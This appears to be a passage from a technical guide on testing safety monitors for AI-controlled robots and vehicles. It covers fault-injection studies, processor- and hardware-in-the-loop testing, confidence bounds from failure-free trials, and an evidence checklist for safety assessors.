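A test run without an accident may mean only that the machine never got into danger. *EAST* (2026) injected faults into 1,600 simulated runs of robots controlled by AI. In 699 runs, the robot violated a safety requirement. In another 531, it encountered the intended danger and stayed safe. In the other 370, it violated no requirement but never encountered the danger, so those runs are not evidence of safety.

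*EAST* also included two useful controls. It repeated all 1,600 runs without the fault, and none produced a false report of a safety violation caused by a fault. Without this control, an engineer may blame the injected fault for an accident that would have happened anyway. It then replayed each faulty run, and every replay matched the original.

A test can also miss hazards that the monitor does not check. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* gave a simulated car faulty high-level commands, such as driving through a restricted area or skipping a checkpoint. In 108 runs, a Simplex monitor designed to prevent collisions detected none of these faults. The car entered restricted areas in about 31% of runs, as often as it did without any monitor. The monitor met its requirements, but they did not mention restricted areas.

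In the same experiment, a monitor that checked the current state against the mission's rules detected 41% of the faults. The car still completed no more missions than it did without a monitor, because the monitor often detected faults too late. A monitor that predicted future states raised the completion rate from 44% to 73%.

### From simulation to the real machine

Testing usually starts with a model, where faults do no damage. In *Formal Analysis of a Fault-Tolerant Extension of the ROSACE Flight Controller*, Bozzano, Fall and colleagues (2026) added triple redundancy to a model of a flight controller and injected sensor noise and failures. Their tool automatically generates and runs the test cases, to a level of coverage the user defines.

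A model cannot show how the finished software will behave on the processor it runs on. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026) describes two further stages of testing. In processor-in-the-loop testing, the software runs on the real flight processor, connected to a simulator that responds to its decisions. This should reveal delays like those that crashed SOTER's drones, if the processor is as busy as it will be in use. Hardware-in-the-loop testing adds real sensors, actuators and control boards.

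Tests on the complete machine are still necessary, as Jäger and colleagues found with their path-following robot. They gave it two backups, one cautious and one faster, and let the monitor switch between them. In a simulation with wheel slip and sensor noise, a look-ahead of 0.5 s kept the robot within its 1 m limit in all ten runs on a winding path. On the real robot, the same look-ahead led to three violations in 43 takeovers, all when the system switched directly to the faster backup. With either backup alone, there were no violations in 86 takeovers, so testing the backups separately would have missed the problem.

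Some faults are too dangerous or expensive to cause on a real machine. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) injected only sensor faults that would not damage the vehicle, and used cardboard boxes in place of other road users. The rover's engineer can use a foam wall. For any fault left out of the physical tests, the safety case should state that the evidence comes only from simulation.

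### What a series of successful tests can prove

If each trial fails with probability p, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If the failure probability is 0.1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 trials is about 5%. An engineer who sees none in 3,000 trials can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure probability is below about 0.1%. For n trials without a failure, the upper limit at the same confidence is about 3/n.

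If a mission includes 1,000 approaches to a wall, a collision risk limit of 0.1% per approach still allows one expected collision per mission. To show that the risk for the whole mission is below 5%, the engineer would need about 60,000 successful trials. If a test reveals a fault and the engineer corrects it, the count has to start again, because the earlier trials tested a different program.

The 3,150 runs planned above would not show that the failure probability is below 0.1% in each case either. Each combination of fault, distance and speed is run only ten times, and ten successes show only that the failure probability for that combination is below about 26%. The runs also deliberately overrepresent dangerous situations, so they don't measure how often the rover would fail in normal use. To measure that, the engineer needs a separate set of trials under conditions chosen at random from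 those in which the rover will work.

Even a very good result applies only to the conditions tested. Jäger and colleagues' 4,000 idealised simulations without a violation limit the failure probability to 0.075% under those conditions. On the real robot, the same look-ahead of one control period led to 27 violations in 48 takeovers. The longest look-ahead, 0.75 s, led to none in 70 takeovers, but this only limits the failure probability to about 4%, and only if takeovers on the same few circular tracks count as independent.

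The calculation does not apply to an adversary, who can search for the one situation in 10,000 that 3,000 random trials would probably miss. Protection against attacks needs an argument that covers everything the attacker could do, such as one showing how many false sensor channels the monitor can tolerate. Musau and colleagues note that, for ordinary uncertainty too, calculating all reachable states covers cases that no finite number of simulations can.

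### What an assessor should ask for

The evidence has to match the exact program, settings and hardware in the finished machine. For each assumption, an assessor can ask for the following:

| Assumption | Evidence | Changes that require retesting |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor reads the true state | Sensor errors measured against an independent reference, including the hardest surfaces, and the results of the bias and frozen-sensor tests | A new sensor, mounting position, estimator or workplace |
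| The switch happens in time | A calculation of the longest delay at each step, and the longest takeover measured under full load | New software on a shared processor, a new network device or an operating-system update |
| The backup works when the monitor calls it | The backup's proof, a diagram of everything it shares with the primary, and records of regular tests from the monitor's order to the brakes | A change in load, tyres, floor, power supply or backup software |
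| Nothing has altered the monitor | A list of who can change its program and settings, failed attempts to change them from the primary's side, and a fingerprint that matches the tested version | A new connection, a change to the isolation settings or any monitor update, including a new threshold |
| The actuators obey | A wiring diagram with no route around the switch, the measured braking force and a test of the independent cut-off | New brakes, motors, wiring or motor-controller software |

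The proof by Bansal and colleagues also depends on two assumptions that are easy to forget. The vehicle must start in a state that its safety software can handle, and it must stay within the conditions for which that software is valid. The assessor should therefore ask what the rover checks before it first moves, and how it would detect that someone had taken it to a wet floor or a steeper ramp.

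Updating the primary does not normally require a new safety proof, but the new version may use more memory or processor time and delay the backup. The engineer should repeat the overload tests unless the isolation enforces the same limits on every primary. The engineer should also recalculate the threshold if the update lets the motors accelerate harder.
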